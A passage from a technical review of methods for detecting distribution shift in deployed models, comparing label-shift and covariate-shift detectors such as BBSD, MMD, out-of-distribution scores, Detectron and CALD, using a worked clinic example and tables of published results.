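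In the earlier comparison on digits and photographs, the domain classifier had to train on half of each batch, and it did badly, especially with 100 images or fewer. Koch and colleagues gave it hundreds or thousands of training images in addition to the test batch. A busy screening programme may have that many new images to spare each week, but a small clinic will not, and would take so long to collect them that it would detect the shift late.

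The two medical studies' results on sex also disagree less than they appear to, because a patient's sex is much easier to see in a chest X-ray, which often shows breast tissue, than in a retinal photograph. The same demographic change can be easy to detect in one kind of image and very hard to detect in another.

### Tables of data, and the gap in text

Many deployed models use tabular data rather than images. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) applied 10 types of shift to 21 tabular datasets, with a random forest as the deployed model. The table shows some of their detection rates with 1,000 rows. Its last column combines soft BBSD with KS tests on the features.

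| Change to the target data | Soft BBSD | KS test on each feature | Domain classifier | BBSD and KS tests together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the largest class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Only one of the smaller classes kept | 60% | 55% | 46% | 73% |
| Small noise in some features | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial changes near the decision boundary | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
| Only rows close to the smallest class kept | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
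| Rows far from the average made rarer | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |

These results follow the same pattern as those for the medical images. BBSD was the best single detector for the two label shifts in the first rows of the table, and the input-based detectors were better at detecting noise and shifts made by selecting data by its features. But the results varied a lot between datasets. The 23% for BBSD in the first row has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

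Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt found that when only one class remained, the domain classifier detected a shift in 46% of the cases and the KS tests in 55%. These results contradict their claim that a domain classifier is not meant to find a label shift because such a shift leaves the feature distribution unchanged.

The rates in the table also differ from ordinary estimates of power because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values from five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the threshold. A single run with a p-value of 0.3 keeps the average above 0.05, even if the other four are close to zero. When the signal is strong but variable, this makes all the detectors look less sensitive than they would in a single run. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with those from the image studies.

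Comparable work on text rarely separates the two shifts. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied real prompts to language models in 192 settings that differed in time, user group or place. Models trained on one set of prompts lost 73% of comparisons, on average, to models trained on prompts like those in the test. Seegmiller and Preum treat all these shifts as covariate shift, and measure distances between sets of prompts without comparing detectors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) runs detectors on windows of language-model traffic to find users trying to copy a model through its answers. It compares incoming queries with harmless traffic and has no separate test for label shift.

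The experiment is difficult with text partly because an open-ended prompt has no class label. Researchers would first have to define one, such as the topic or whether the request is harmful, and then change how often each class appears while keeping the wording within each class fixed. Until someone does this, the image and table results are the best guide to text, though not a very reliable one.

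### What a second detector adds

Nobody knows in advance which kind of shift a deployed model will meet, so it makes sense to run an output-based and an input-based detector together. Roschewitz and colleagues pair soft BBSD with MMD on self-supervised features and call the combination "Duo". With 1,000 test images, Duo detected nearly every shift more than 80% of the time in all their datasets. Used alone, BBSD was poor at detecting changes in patients' sex, and MMD was poor at detecting changes in the class mix.

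Pairing detectors also worked well on tabular data. With 1,000 rows, BBSD combined with KS tests on the features was right in 75% of cases, compared with 69% for the KS tests alone and 54% for BBSD alone. These cases included one per dataset with no shift. Some of the gain came from the alarm threshold rather than the pairing, because Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt adjusted the threshold to each dataset for the pair but used the standard threshold for the single detectors. When applied to the single detectors, the same adjustment made them more sensitive too.

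Features and predictions can also be combined in one test. Kore and colleagues ran MMD on 512 autoencoder features and 14 predictions together, and this was usually their most sensitive detector. A single test needs no correction for multiple testing, but the predictions may have little influence among so many features. On tabular data, a domain classifier trained on both features and predictions was right in 63% of cases with 1,000 rows, no better than the ordinary domain classifier's 66%. Separate tests also let an operator see which one fired.

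### The cost in false alarms

Two detectors that each use α = 0.05 can together give a false alarm up to 10% of the time. The Bonferroni correction limits this to 5% by running each detector at 0.025, but this reduces power.

For the clinic, using both detectors reduces power only modestly. Its output-based detector needed about 945 patients to detect a rise in illness from 10% to 15% with 80% power. At α = 0.025, it needs about 1,140, roughly a fifth more. If the clinic keeps the batch at 945, power falls to 72%. But the pair can also catch the change of scanners.

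How much sensitivity each detector loses depends on how the operator divides α. Duo splits α equally among MMD and the tests for each class, so with a two-class model MMD runs at 0.05/3, or 0.017, even though one of the class tests is redundant. If MMD uses 999 shuffles, its p-value can't be lower than 0.001, so with 50 or more classes it could never fire. Giving half of α to MMD and dividing the other half among the classes avoids this. A clinic that worries more about outbreaks than about scanners could instead give BBSD 0.04 and MMD 0.01.

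The correction controls the false alarm rate only if each test is valid. Roschewitz and colleagues measured false alarms by drawing batches with no shift, and the rates were close to 5% for most datasets. On mammograms, both BBSD and Duo raised false alarms somewhat too often. They attribute this to the very unequal class sizes, which they say can produce small differences between random batches. But a valid test's threshold already allows for such chance differences. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also found the opposite effect on their most unbalanced tables, where BBSD's p-values were too high and alarms were therefore too rare.

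Another possible cause is that each mammography exam contains four images of the same patient, while the KS formula assumes that all images are independent. If the four predictions in an exam were identical, 250 exams would provide 250 independent observations instead of 1,000, and the formula would set the threshold at half the correct value. Roschewitz and colleagues kept exams together when they shuffled images for MMD, and that test's false alarm rate stayed near 5%. Running the KS test on one prediction per exam would show whether this is the cause.

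Operators can also set thresholds empirically. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split each source dataset at random 100 times, ran the detector on the halves and set the threshold at the 5th percentile of the p-values. For two-class datasets, the resulting threshold for BBSD averaged 0.089, against 0.025 under the Bonferroni correction, so the correction was too strict and lost power. But 100 splits give only a rough estimate of the 5th percentile. Even if the splits were fully independent, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. More splits would narrow that range, and they would take more computing time but no new data.

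No correction can fix a pair of detectors if one of them compares samples that differ for a trivial reason. At Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer, Pullu and colleagues ran KS tests on 11 columns of a table with 137.5 million rows. The tests fired on every batch, whether or not the researchers had added an artificial shift. Some columns held identifiers, and the reference sample came from the first rows of a separate table, so its identifiers covered a different range from those in the batches. A pair that combined these tests with a reliable detector would also have fired on every batch.

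## Detectors that judge one input at a time

The detectors described so far compare a batch of inputs or predictions with a reference sample. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector judges each input alone. It computes a score s(x) and marks the input as unfamiliar if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. The threshold is often set so that the detector marks 5% of source inputs. The system can then withhold its prediction for a marked input or pass the input to a person.

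*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual scores into those that use the model's outputs and those that measure distances between features. The simplest output score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the model's highest predicted probability. A low value indicates low confidence. The energy score is the logarithm of Σ exp(z_c), where z_c is the model's raw score for class c. It retains the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax removes when it converts them to probabilities that sum to 1.

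The best-known distance score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

d(x) = min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Here φ(x) is the input's list of features, μ_c is the average of φ over the training examples of class c, and Σ is the covariance of φ within classes. The inverse covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary little. A nearest-neighbour score uses the distance to the closest training examples instead of the distance to the class averages.

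### An outbreak without an unusual patient

These detectors are unsuitable for detecting label shift among known classes, because only the class proportions change and a single input can't show that. In the clinic's outbreak, illness rises from 10% to 30%, but every patient is still either ill or healthy, and each group's scans look the same as before. The score depends only on the scan, so a given scan gets the same score during the outbreak as it would have a year earlier.

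*COOkeD* (2025) states the usual convention that an OOD detector should mark inputs from new classes and accept all inputs from known ones. A detector that did this perfectly would mark nobody in the outbreak. Improving a detector by this standard therefore doesn't help it detect label shift, and may make it worse at doing so.

Real detectors are imperfect and do mark some known inputs, but there is a limit to how much a label shift can change the number of marks. Dividing the mixture formula for q(x) by p(x) and applying Bayes' rule gives

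q(x)/p(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) × q(y)/p(y)

The right side is a weighted average of the class ratios, so no input's frequency can grow by a larger factor than that of the class that grew most. The outbreak triples the share of ill patients, but a scan with the finding becomes only 1.82 times as common (up from 17% to 31%), because about half of the patients with the finding before the outbreak were healthy. A detector that marked 5% of patients before the outbreak can therefore mark at most 9.1% during it, whatever score it uses.

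The AUROC, the usual measure in this literature, also shows this limit. In this example, it is the probability that a random patient from the outbreak gets a more suspicious score than a random earlier patient, with ties counted as half. For two classes it equals 0.5 + Δ(a − 0.5), where Δ is the rise in the share of ill patients and a is the AUROC between ill and healthy patients. Since Δ is 0.2 here, even a score that separated the ill from the healthy perfectly would reach only 0.6.

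### When one class already gets low confidence

Average anomaly scores can still change, as in the clinic's example. If the model is well calibrated, it gives a patient with the finding a 47% chance of being ill and a 53% chance of being healthy, though the clinic flags such patients anyway. It gives a patient without the finding a 97.6% chance of being healthy. The anomaly score is 1 minus the highest probability, so it is 0.47 for patients with the finding and 0.024 for those without. More patients have the finding during the outbreak, so the average score rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

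The average anomaly score rises in the outbreak because more patients are ill, and ill patients average 0.38 while healthy ones average 0.07. No patient's scan has become more unusual, so the rise is not a true counterexample. An operator who took it as a sign of unfamiliar scans would look for the wrong cause. Withholding the prediction, the usual response to a flagged input, would also do harm. If the system withheld every prediction with less than 90% confidence, 31% of patients would go without one instead of 17%, including 80% of those who are ill.

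Whether the average anomaly score rises or falls also depends on which class is harder for the model. If the share of patients who are ill fell from 10% to 2%, the average would drop to 0.075. A monitor that alerts only when scores rise would miss this shift.

### Pooling the scores

A detector that scores one input at a time becomes a batch test when someone monitors its average score. A KS test can also compare the scores from a batch with those from a reference sample. This is an ordinary two-sample test with the score as its only feature.

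Pooling inputs makes a shift much easier to detect. A detector limited to marking 5% of earlier patients would mark a single outbreak patient at most 9.1% of the time. But by the sample-size formula used for the clinic, about 65 patients are enough to detect a rise in low-confidence scans from 17% to 31% with 80% probability. The operator has to compare the number of marked inputs with the number expected. If the detector marks 5% of source inputs, raising an alarm whenever a batch contains any marked input would give a false alarm in 99% of batches of 100 independent source inputs.

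MSP is a poor feature for such a test because it doesn't record which class the model predicted. In the earlier example of an epidemic, where the disease leaves faint traces in 25 features, ill and healthy patients lie equally far from the model's threshold, on opposite sides. If the model was trained on equal numbers of each, it is equally confident about both groups, so the epidemic doesn't change the distribution of MSP. A test on MSP therefore can't detect the epidemic with any batch size, although BBSD on the same model would catch it easily.

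### New classes are a different problem

A class that the source lacks has p(y) = 0, so neither the ratio q(y)/p(y) nor the evidence from one input has an upper limit. If a new disease leaves a shadow that no earlier scan contained, the first such patient can be enough to reveal the shift. New classes also break one of BBSD's premises, so a detector that judges single inputs can help where label-shift methods fail. It can do so only if the new class looks different. If the new disease produces the same findings as the old mix of patients, the detector can't tell its scans from earlier ones.

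These detectors tend to miss more images from a new class when it is close to the old ones. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested standard detectors on a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a threshold that marks 5% of images from known classes, the Mahalanobis detector marked 79% of a set of nature photographs from iNaturalist, 51% of the images in NINCO (a harder set of new classes) and 16% of those in SSB-Hard.

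Suppose a new disease affects 2% of the clinic's patients, and a detector marks half of their scans and 5% of all others. The share of scans marked rises from 5% to 5.9%, a change that takes about 4,800 patients to notice by counting. But one in six marked scans shows the new disease, compared with one in fifty of all scans. A radiologist who examined ten marked scans, which the clinic would collect from about 170 patients, would have an 84% chance of seeing at least one case. For new classes, a detector may therefore be more useful for choosing which inputs a person should examine than for raising an alarm.

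### What "semantic shift" means

Much of this literature calls the arrival of new classes "semantic shift", and the formal definitions often don't distinguish it from label shift. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift as any difference in P(Y) between training and test data. The clinic's outbreak meets that definition, but the paper's next sentence ties semantic shift to detecting unseen classes, and the outbreak contains none.

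*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) applies the term "label shift" to a new class. Its illustration adds a third class to a plot of two, but its formula is the standard one, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. The formula cannot describe the illustration because the source distribution has no p(x|y) for a class it does not contain. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) also equates label shifts with semantic shifts, and tests only new classes.

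*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) defines semantic shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays approximately the same. Taken literally, this definition describes nearly pure concept shift, which no detector can catch from inputs alone. Detectors can find new classes only because new classes usually change p(x).

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for novel classes and "label shift" for changes such as class reweighting. The distinction matters when choosing a monitor, because excellent results on semantic shift show that a detector can recognize unfamiliar objects but don't test whether it would notice an outbreak of a familiar disease.

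### New objects and new styles

Even when a detector is meant to find new classes, a flagged image may instead show a known object in an unfamiliar style. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) give evidence of this in *ImageNet-OOD*. They collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes, drawing on the larger collection from which ImageNet came so that the images would differ from ImageNet in subject but little in style. They compared these with restyled pictures of known classes, such as drawings and sketches, using nine detectors and 13 networks.

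A detector of new classes should react more strongly to new objects than to restyled pictures of known ones. On average over the networks, every detector did the reverse. The AUROC was 0.48 for MSP and 0.38 for the Mahalanobis distance against a set of artistic renditions called ImageNet-R, and 0.46 and 0.31 against sketches. One possible reason is that a sketch is further from a photograph than one photograph is from another. Yang and colleagues checked this by grouping images by their distance from ImageNet, as measured by a separate network. At similar distances, three newer detectors, including energy, still reacted more strongly to the restyled pictures.

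In the benchmark from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), however, the AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 40% from the smallest to the largest difference in meaning between old and new classes. The detectors therefore responded to new classes, but changes in style also affected them.

Two studies from 2026 allow a rough comparison on more recent networks. Karmacharya and colleagues measured how well detectors separate images of new classes from ImageNet images, and Gabetni and colleagues measured how well they separate altered versions of the same classes. Both used the same network design, a vision transformer. The altered sets are ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-C (corruptions such as blur and noise) and ImageNet-R.

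| Score (AUROC) | New classes: SSB-Hard | New classes: NINCO | New classes: iNaturalist | Known classes: ImageNet-V2 | Known classes: ImageNet-C | Known classes: ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The Mahalanobis distance separates artistic renditions of known objects from ordinary photographs just as well as it separates NINCO's new classes. It reacts to blur and noise more than to the new classes in SSB-Hard but less than to those in iNaturalist. So whether these detectors respond more to style or to class depends on how large each change is. The scores mostly measure how far an image is from the training data, and that distance doesn't show whether the style or the class changed.

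Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, compared the two kinds of change on small photographs. Some batches contained only known classes, some contained known classes with altered lighting or colour, and some were half new classes. MSP, energy and the Mahalanobis distance separated the new classes from unaltered batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but from altered known classes with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57. A monitor that also used labels reached 0.99, but it needs labels for the new classes, which an operator would have only after learning that those classes exist.

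Changes in style do less harm in some settings. Noda and colleagues tested detectors based on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They divided ImageNet's classes into known and new ones, often separating close relatives such as two breeds of dog, and the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. Adding restyled images of both known and new classes lowered it by only 4 to 7 points. This test is easier than the 2023 one, where only the known classes had an unusual style. But the loss can be large even when both known and new classes change. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), where changes such as weather or sensor noise affect both, the AUROC of detectors that rely on information from the training data drops to around 0.5.

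The choice of features also matters. Yang, Kar and colleagues trained networks on eight specialized collections, including tissue samples, satellite images and photographs of food. The Mahalanobis detector reached an average AUROC of 0.91 on pictures of a different kind, but only 0.72 on new classes from the same collection. With features from a self-supervised network, the figures were 0.996 and 0.62. The pictures of a different kind also showed new classes, so their scores don't isolate the effect of style. Still, the results suggest that self-supervised features, which did so well on subtle covariate shifts, can be a poor choice for finding a new disease on scans from a familiar machine.

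Detectors that learn from examples of unfamiliar data can look better than they are. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted a linear detector to ImageNet features and several sets of unfamiliar images. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on new images from a set used in the fitting, but 0.92 on a set that wasn't. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 0.95 and 0.75, and a score that needed no unfamiliar examples reached 0.81. The fitted detector had largely learned to recognize particular datasets. A clinic that wants to detect new diseases could run a more relevant test by leaving a known disease out of the training data and checking whether the detector flags scans of it from the clinic's own machines.

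## Detectors aimed at lost accuracy

Operators usually want an alarm only when a shift has made a model less accurate. Several detectors are designed to flag these harmful shifts, which lower accuracy by more than a chosen tolerance, and ignore benign ones, all without labels.

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model as well as the data. Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, illustrate this with two classifiers that learned from different features of the same data. The same shift leaves one unaffected and makes the other useless, so a test that uses only the inputs gives the same result for both and must be wrong about one. Their detector, MD3, counts the inputs that fall near the decision boundary, where the classifier has low confidence. It will miss errors that the classifier makes with high confidence.

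### How much accuracy a new class mix costs

A model's error rate is the total probability of the pairs of x and y that it gets wrong. Subtracting the old error rate from the new one, as *When to Trust a PFN* does, gives

accuracy lost = Σ p(x, y) × [q(x, y)/p(x, y) − 1]

where the sum covers only the pairs that the model gets wrong. A shift among the examples that it gets right does no harm in itself, however large it is.

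Under label shift, the ratio is q(y)/p(y). If e(y) is the model's error rate on class y, the formula becomes

accuracy lost = Σ_y [q(y) − p(y)] × e(y)

The changes in class frequency add up to zero, so a model with the same error rate on every class loses no accuracy. With two classes, the loss is the rise in the share of ill patients times the error rate on ill patients minus the error rate on healthy ones. The clinic's model is wrong about 20% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the outbreak lowers its accuracy by 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 2 percentage points. The more cautious model from the sample-size comparison misses 60% of ill patients and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones. Its accuracy falls by 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.02), or 11.6 points, from 92.2% to 80.6%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the outbreak is harmful only for the more cautious model.

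### Training a copy to contradict the model

The Detectron, from Ginsberg and colleagues, measures how easily a copy of the deployed model can be trained to disagree with it on a new batch while still answering correctly on the source data. This is hard when the new inputs resemble the source inputs, because an answer that differs from the deployed model's on a new input will usually be wrong for similar source inputs. It is easier when the source data do little to constrain the copy's answers on the new inputs, since the copy can then change those answers with almost no loss of accuracy on the source data.

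With two classes, the copy trains on the opposite of the model's answer. With more, it learns to spread its probability evenly over every class except the one the model chose. Each new input has a weight of 1/(m + 1), where m is the size of the batch. Contradicting the model on every input in a batch of ten therefore counts for 10/11 in total, less than one correct answer on the source data, so the source data take priority.

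The Detectron trains up to five copies of the model in turn, each on the inputs where the earlier copies still agreed with the model. Its statistic is the share of the batch on which at least one copy disagrees with the model. To set a threshold, it repeats the procedure on 100 fresh batches from the source and takes the 95th percentile. This comparison with source batches is essential because copies that train for too long disagree with the model on nearly everything, even if nothing has changed. A second version compares the entropy of the predictions averaged over the model and its copies, which measures how uncertain the combined prediction is.

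Ginsberg and colleagues tested both versions on a newly collected set of CIFAR-10 photographs, on tissue slides from another hospital (Camelyon17) and on heart patients from other health systems (UCI Heart). These are the detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate, with 10 and then 50 new examples:

| Detector | Photographs | Tissue slides | Heart patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 83% | 97%, 96% | 24%, 82% |
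| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 92% | 97%, 100% | 45%, 100% |
| Soft BBSD | 7%, 12% | 16%, 87% | 13%, 46% |
| Domain classifier | 3%, 4% | 11%, 59% | 15%, 98% |

The Detectron needs very few examples to detect a shift. But all three shifts tested lowered accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Detectron would also raise an alarm for a harmless shift.

Training copies for every batch is slow and requires the original training data, which privacy rules may prevent a hospital from keeping. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid both problems with D3M. During training, D3M learns a probability distribution over the weights of the model's last layer. It can then sample many alternative models that fit the source data. Its statistic is the highest rate at which any one of them predicts differently from the deployed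 model.

On hospital records, D3M seldom fired on patients admitted after the training period, for whom a model of 14-day mortality did about as well as before. It fired when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to many older ones and did much worse. Its detection rate was erratic on small batches. With 50 heart patients, it averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. D3M also had an easier threshold in this comparison, because it was allowed 10% false alarms, while the rates listed for its competitors are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues had measured at 5%.

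Disagreement shows that the source data don't determine the answer, but the deployed model may still be right. If the clinic's new scanner prints a mark in the corner of every image, a copy can learn to reverse its answer whenever it sees the mark, while the deployed model may ignore the mark and remain as accurate as before. Nguyen and colleagues accept this in their theory, where a shift counts as deteriorating if it leaves the model's performance uncertain.

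They also try to prove that enough disagreement implies lost accuracy, assuming the correct label for each input hasn't changed. The proof requires the disagreement rate to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. But the probability of any event, including disagreement between two fixed models, can rise by at most the distance itself. No real shift can meet the condition, so the link between disagreement and lost accuracy rests on experiments.

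Ginsberg and colleagues warn that the Detectron may also miss harmful shifts if the type of model is too simple for the problem. Suppose the true boundary between two classes curves in a region that the source data barely cover. Models limited to straight boundaries may all agree there and still be wrong.

### CALD and tabular foundation models

*When to Trust a PFN* introduces CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which applies the idea to tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL. Developers train such a model once, on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it labelled rows together with new ones, and it predicts the missing labels without further training, so there is no task-specific training run for a detector to repeat.

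CALD sets aside some labelled source rows, called the anchor, and takes a batch of 128 new rows. Over 50 training steps, it adjusts the decoder, the last part of the network, to predict the anchor's labels correctly while disagreeing with the network's original predictions on the batch. These two goals conflict when the batch resembles the source, which keeps the loss on the anchor high. They interfere less when the batch differs from the source, so CALD raises an alarm when that loss is unusually low. It resets the decoder before each new batch.

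The threshold comes from 50 batches of source data. At α = 0.05, this limits the false-alarm rate to 0.05 + 1/51, or about 7%, and the measured averages were between 6.4% and 6.8%. The limit applies only if the operator fixes all settings in advance. For their main results, the researchers chose each dataset's learning rate using data they knew had shifted. A single fixed rate gave almost the same AUROC on average, but for the new CIFAR-10 photographs with TabICL, it fell from 0.996 to 0.77.

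The main comparison covers seven harmful and seven benign shifts. CALD detected six of the harmful shifts at least 99% of the time when it used whichever foundation model did better on each dataset. But an operator has to choose a model beforehand, and with TabPFN, CALD detected the change of hospital in the tissue slides only 19% of the time. For benign shifts, CALD with the better model raised an alarm at most 8% of the time on four datasets, while MMD raised one every time on five of the seven shifts.

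CALD failed most clearly on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission. In Bank Marketing, the new data are sales calls made after the financial crash of September 2008, and accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. In Diabetes Readmission, the new data are planned rather than emergency admissions, and accuracy rose by 2.3 points. CALD still fired at least 92% of the time on both.

### Label shift and concept shift under control

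Real shifts like these mix several kinds of change. To separate them, the researchers ran TabPFN on ten datasets with artificial shifts. For label shift, they resampled each batch so that its class mix was very different but the inputs within each class stayed the same. For concept shift, they kept the inputs and swapped the labels between classes, which turns most correct predictions into errors.

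They report the AUROC, here the probability that a random shifted batch gets a more suspicious score than a random unshifted one.

| Dataset | AUROC, label shift | AUROC, concept shift | AUROC, no shift | Accuracy lost under concept shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covertype | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 87.2 |
| PACS | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 96.7 |
| Folktables | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 61.4 |
| Adult Income | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 64.9 |
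| Camelyon17 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 91.3 |
| Credit Default | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 66.5 |
| Waterbirds | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 98.2 |
| UCI Heart | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 52.2 |
| Diabetes Readmission | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 77.3 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 82.7 |

Concept shift cut accuracy by 52 to 98 points, yet on nine of the ten datasets the AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. This was inevitable because the inputs were the same. The exception was Covertype, a dataset of forest types, where the AUROC was 0.79 because the researchers drew the batches class by class, so relabelling also slightly changed which inputs they drew.

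CALD detected label shift with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00 on seven datasets, although the shift barely changed the model's accuracy. CALD is supposed to ignore such shifts, so an alarm on any of these seven would be false by its own standard. On Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, the AUROC was only 0.57 and 0.58, because the inputs of the different classes overlap so heavily that even a drastic change in the class mix hardly alters the inputs. In the main comparison, these were also the only two datasets where CALD usually raised an alarm on the real, benign shift with both foundation models. CALD can therefore react strongly to a new kind of customer or patient and still miss a large change in the share who buy the product or return to hospital.

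On UCI Heart, the AUROC was 0.88 even with no shift. The researchers attribute this to a quirk in how they split the source data, which made supposedly unshifted batches look different from the reference. The AUROCs under label shift (0.76) and concept shift (0.87) are both lower, so neither is evidence that the detector caught the shift.

A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee an alarm. On the real shift in Adult Income, from men to women, CALD with the same fixed settings had an AUROC of 1.00 and never fired. This is possible only if the AUROC ignores direction, because the anchor loss rose and CALD reacts only to a fall. Ignoring direction would also explain why all ten AUROCs with no shift are above 0.5. Even if the scores move the right way, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a detection rate of only about 63% at a 5% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.58 to about 9%, assuming normally distributed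 scores with equal spread. The experiment used only two random seeds, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's predicted probabilities give a more direct estimate of its accuracy. If the probabilities are correct, the average probability the model assigns to its predictions equals the share of them that are right. In the source data, the clinic's model is right for 47% of the patients it flags and 97.6% of the others. If it outputs these figures as its confidence, the estimate is 0.17 × 0.47 + 0.83 × 0.976, or 89%, which is its true accuracy. After a shift, the proportions of flagged and unflagged patients may change, but the model still outputs 47% and 97.6%.

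| Change at the clinic | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner B, 40% to 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Referrals, finding 17% to 34% | 80% | 80% |
| Only patients under 50 | 89% | 86% |
| Outbreak | 82% | 87% |
| Outbreak, with the cautious model | 90% | 81% |
| Stricter guideline | 89% | 84% |

Covariate shift leaves p(y|x) unchanged, so the estimate remains correct if the model's probabilities are right for every kind of input, not just on average over the source. In the earlier example of patients under 50, the 47% was an average of 30% for younger flagged patients and 64% for older ones. When only younger patients come in, the estimate misses the whole loss of accuracy. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that models calibrated on the source often lose their calibration under covariate shift, and that most remedies use importance weighting. In the example, giving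 more weight to the younger source patients would lower the 47% to 30%.

Label shift changes p(y|x), so even probabilities that were right for every input become wrong, and the estimate can overstate or understate the loss of accuracy. During the outbreak, the clinic's model is correct for 77% of the patients it flags, but its confidence in those predictions is still 47%, so the estimate overstates the loss. The cautious model remains too confident that the patients it doesn't flag are healthy, so the estimate misses most of an 11.6-point loss.

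An operator who knows that the cause is label shift can estimate the new class mix with BBSE, correct the probabilities and get the true 87% for the clinic's model. The same correction would be a mistake for the change in referrals, where it would replace a correct estimate of 80% with 87%. An operator can't correct for concept shift this way, because nothing in the inputs shows that the probabilities are out of date. Solozobov cites work by Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) in which confidence gave good estimates of performance but calibration broke down under severe drift.

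### Combining disagreement with confidence

*When to Trust a PFN* also tests a version of CALD that fires only if the anchor loss is unusually low and the model's confidence has dropped. The second condition can only remove alarms, so it can't raise the false-alarm rate. The confidence drop is the model's average probability for the true labels of source examples, minus its average probability for its own predictions on the new batch. Even without a shift, this difference isn't zero. A calibrated two-class model that is always 80% confident gives the true label an average probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, so its drop is −12 points. The threshold has to allow for this offset.

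On 15 test cases with TabPFN, the combination raised no alarm on benign shifts 83% of the time, up from 50%, and detected 77% of harmful ones, down from 80%. On Diabetes Readmission, the rate of benign shifts without an alarm rose from 0% to 100%. On Bank Marketing it stayed at 23%, because the model's confidence dropped sharply even though its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points.

The results for each dataset also allow a comparison with the confidence drop alone:

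| Alarm rule | Silence on benign shifts | Detection of harmful shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Low anchor loss | 50% | 80% |
| Confidence drop | 76% | 97% |
| Both | 83% | 77% |

In this experiment, most of the detector's performance came from the simpler signal. Also requiring a low anchor loss raised the share of benign shifts that triggered no alarm by 7 percentage points, but lowered the detection rate by 20 points. The extra requirement may still be worthwhile for an operator who distrusts the model's calibration and wants separate evidence of a shift before acting. But under the combined rule, an overconfident model would suppress correct alarms regardless of the anchor loss.

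### What "harmful" can mean without labels

The line between harmful and benign in these experiments depends partly on sample size. The threshold of 4.8 points is √(ln 20/1,280), the largest drop that the researchers would attribute to chance when they measured accuracy on 1,280 examples. With ten times as many examples, the threshold would be 1.5 points, and four of the seven benign shifts (Credit Default, Folktables, Bank Marketing and CelebA) would count as harmful. If the detector raised no alarm on those four, it may have missed a small but real loss.

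Accuracy can also be the wrong measure of harm. In the outbreak, the clinic's accuracy falls by only 2 points, but missed illnesses rise from 2 to 6 per 100 people seen, while false positives fall from 9 to 7. If a missed illness is five times as bad as a false positive, the total harm per 100 people rises from the equivalent of 19 false positives to 37. A detector that tolerates a 5-point loss of accuracy would correctly raise no alarm, despite this increase in harm.

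Without labels, a detector can call a shift harmful only under assumptions about the shift. Disagreement shows that the source data don't determine the correct labels for the new inputs. A confidence-based estimate gives the accuracy if p(y|x) is unchanged and the model's probabilities are correct for the new inputs. If the shift is a pure label shift, the accuracy can be calculated from the class error rates and an estimate of the new class mix. When flags rise from 17% to 34%, the clinic's accuracy is 80% under the first assumption and 87% under the second. An operator who tolerates a 5-point drop would therefore need to know which kind of shift had occurred before calling it harmful.

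## Telling the two shifts apart without labels

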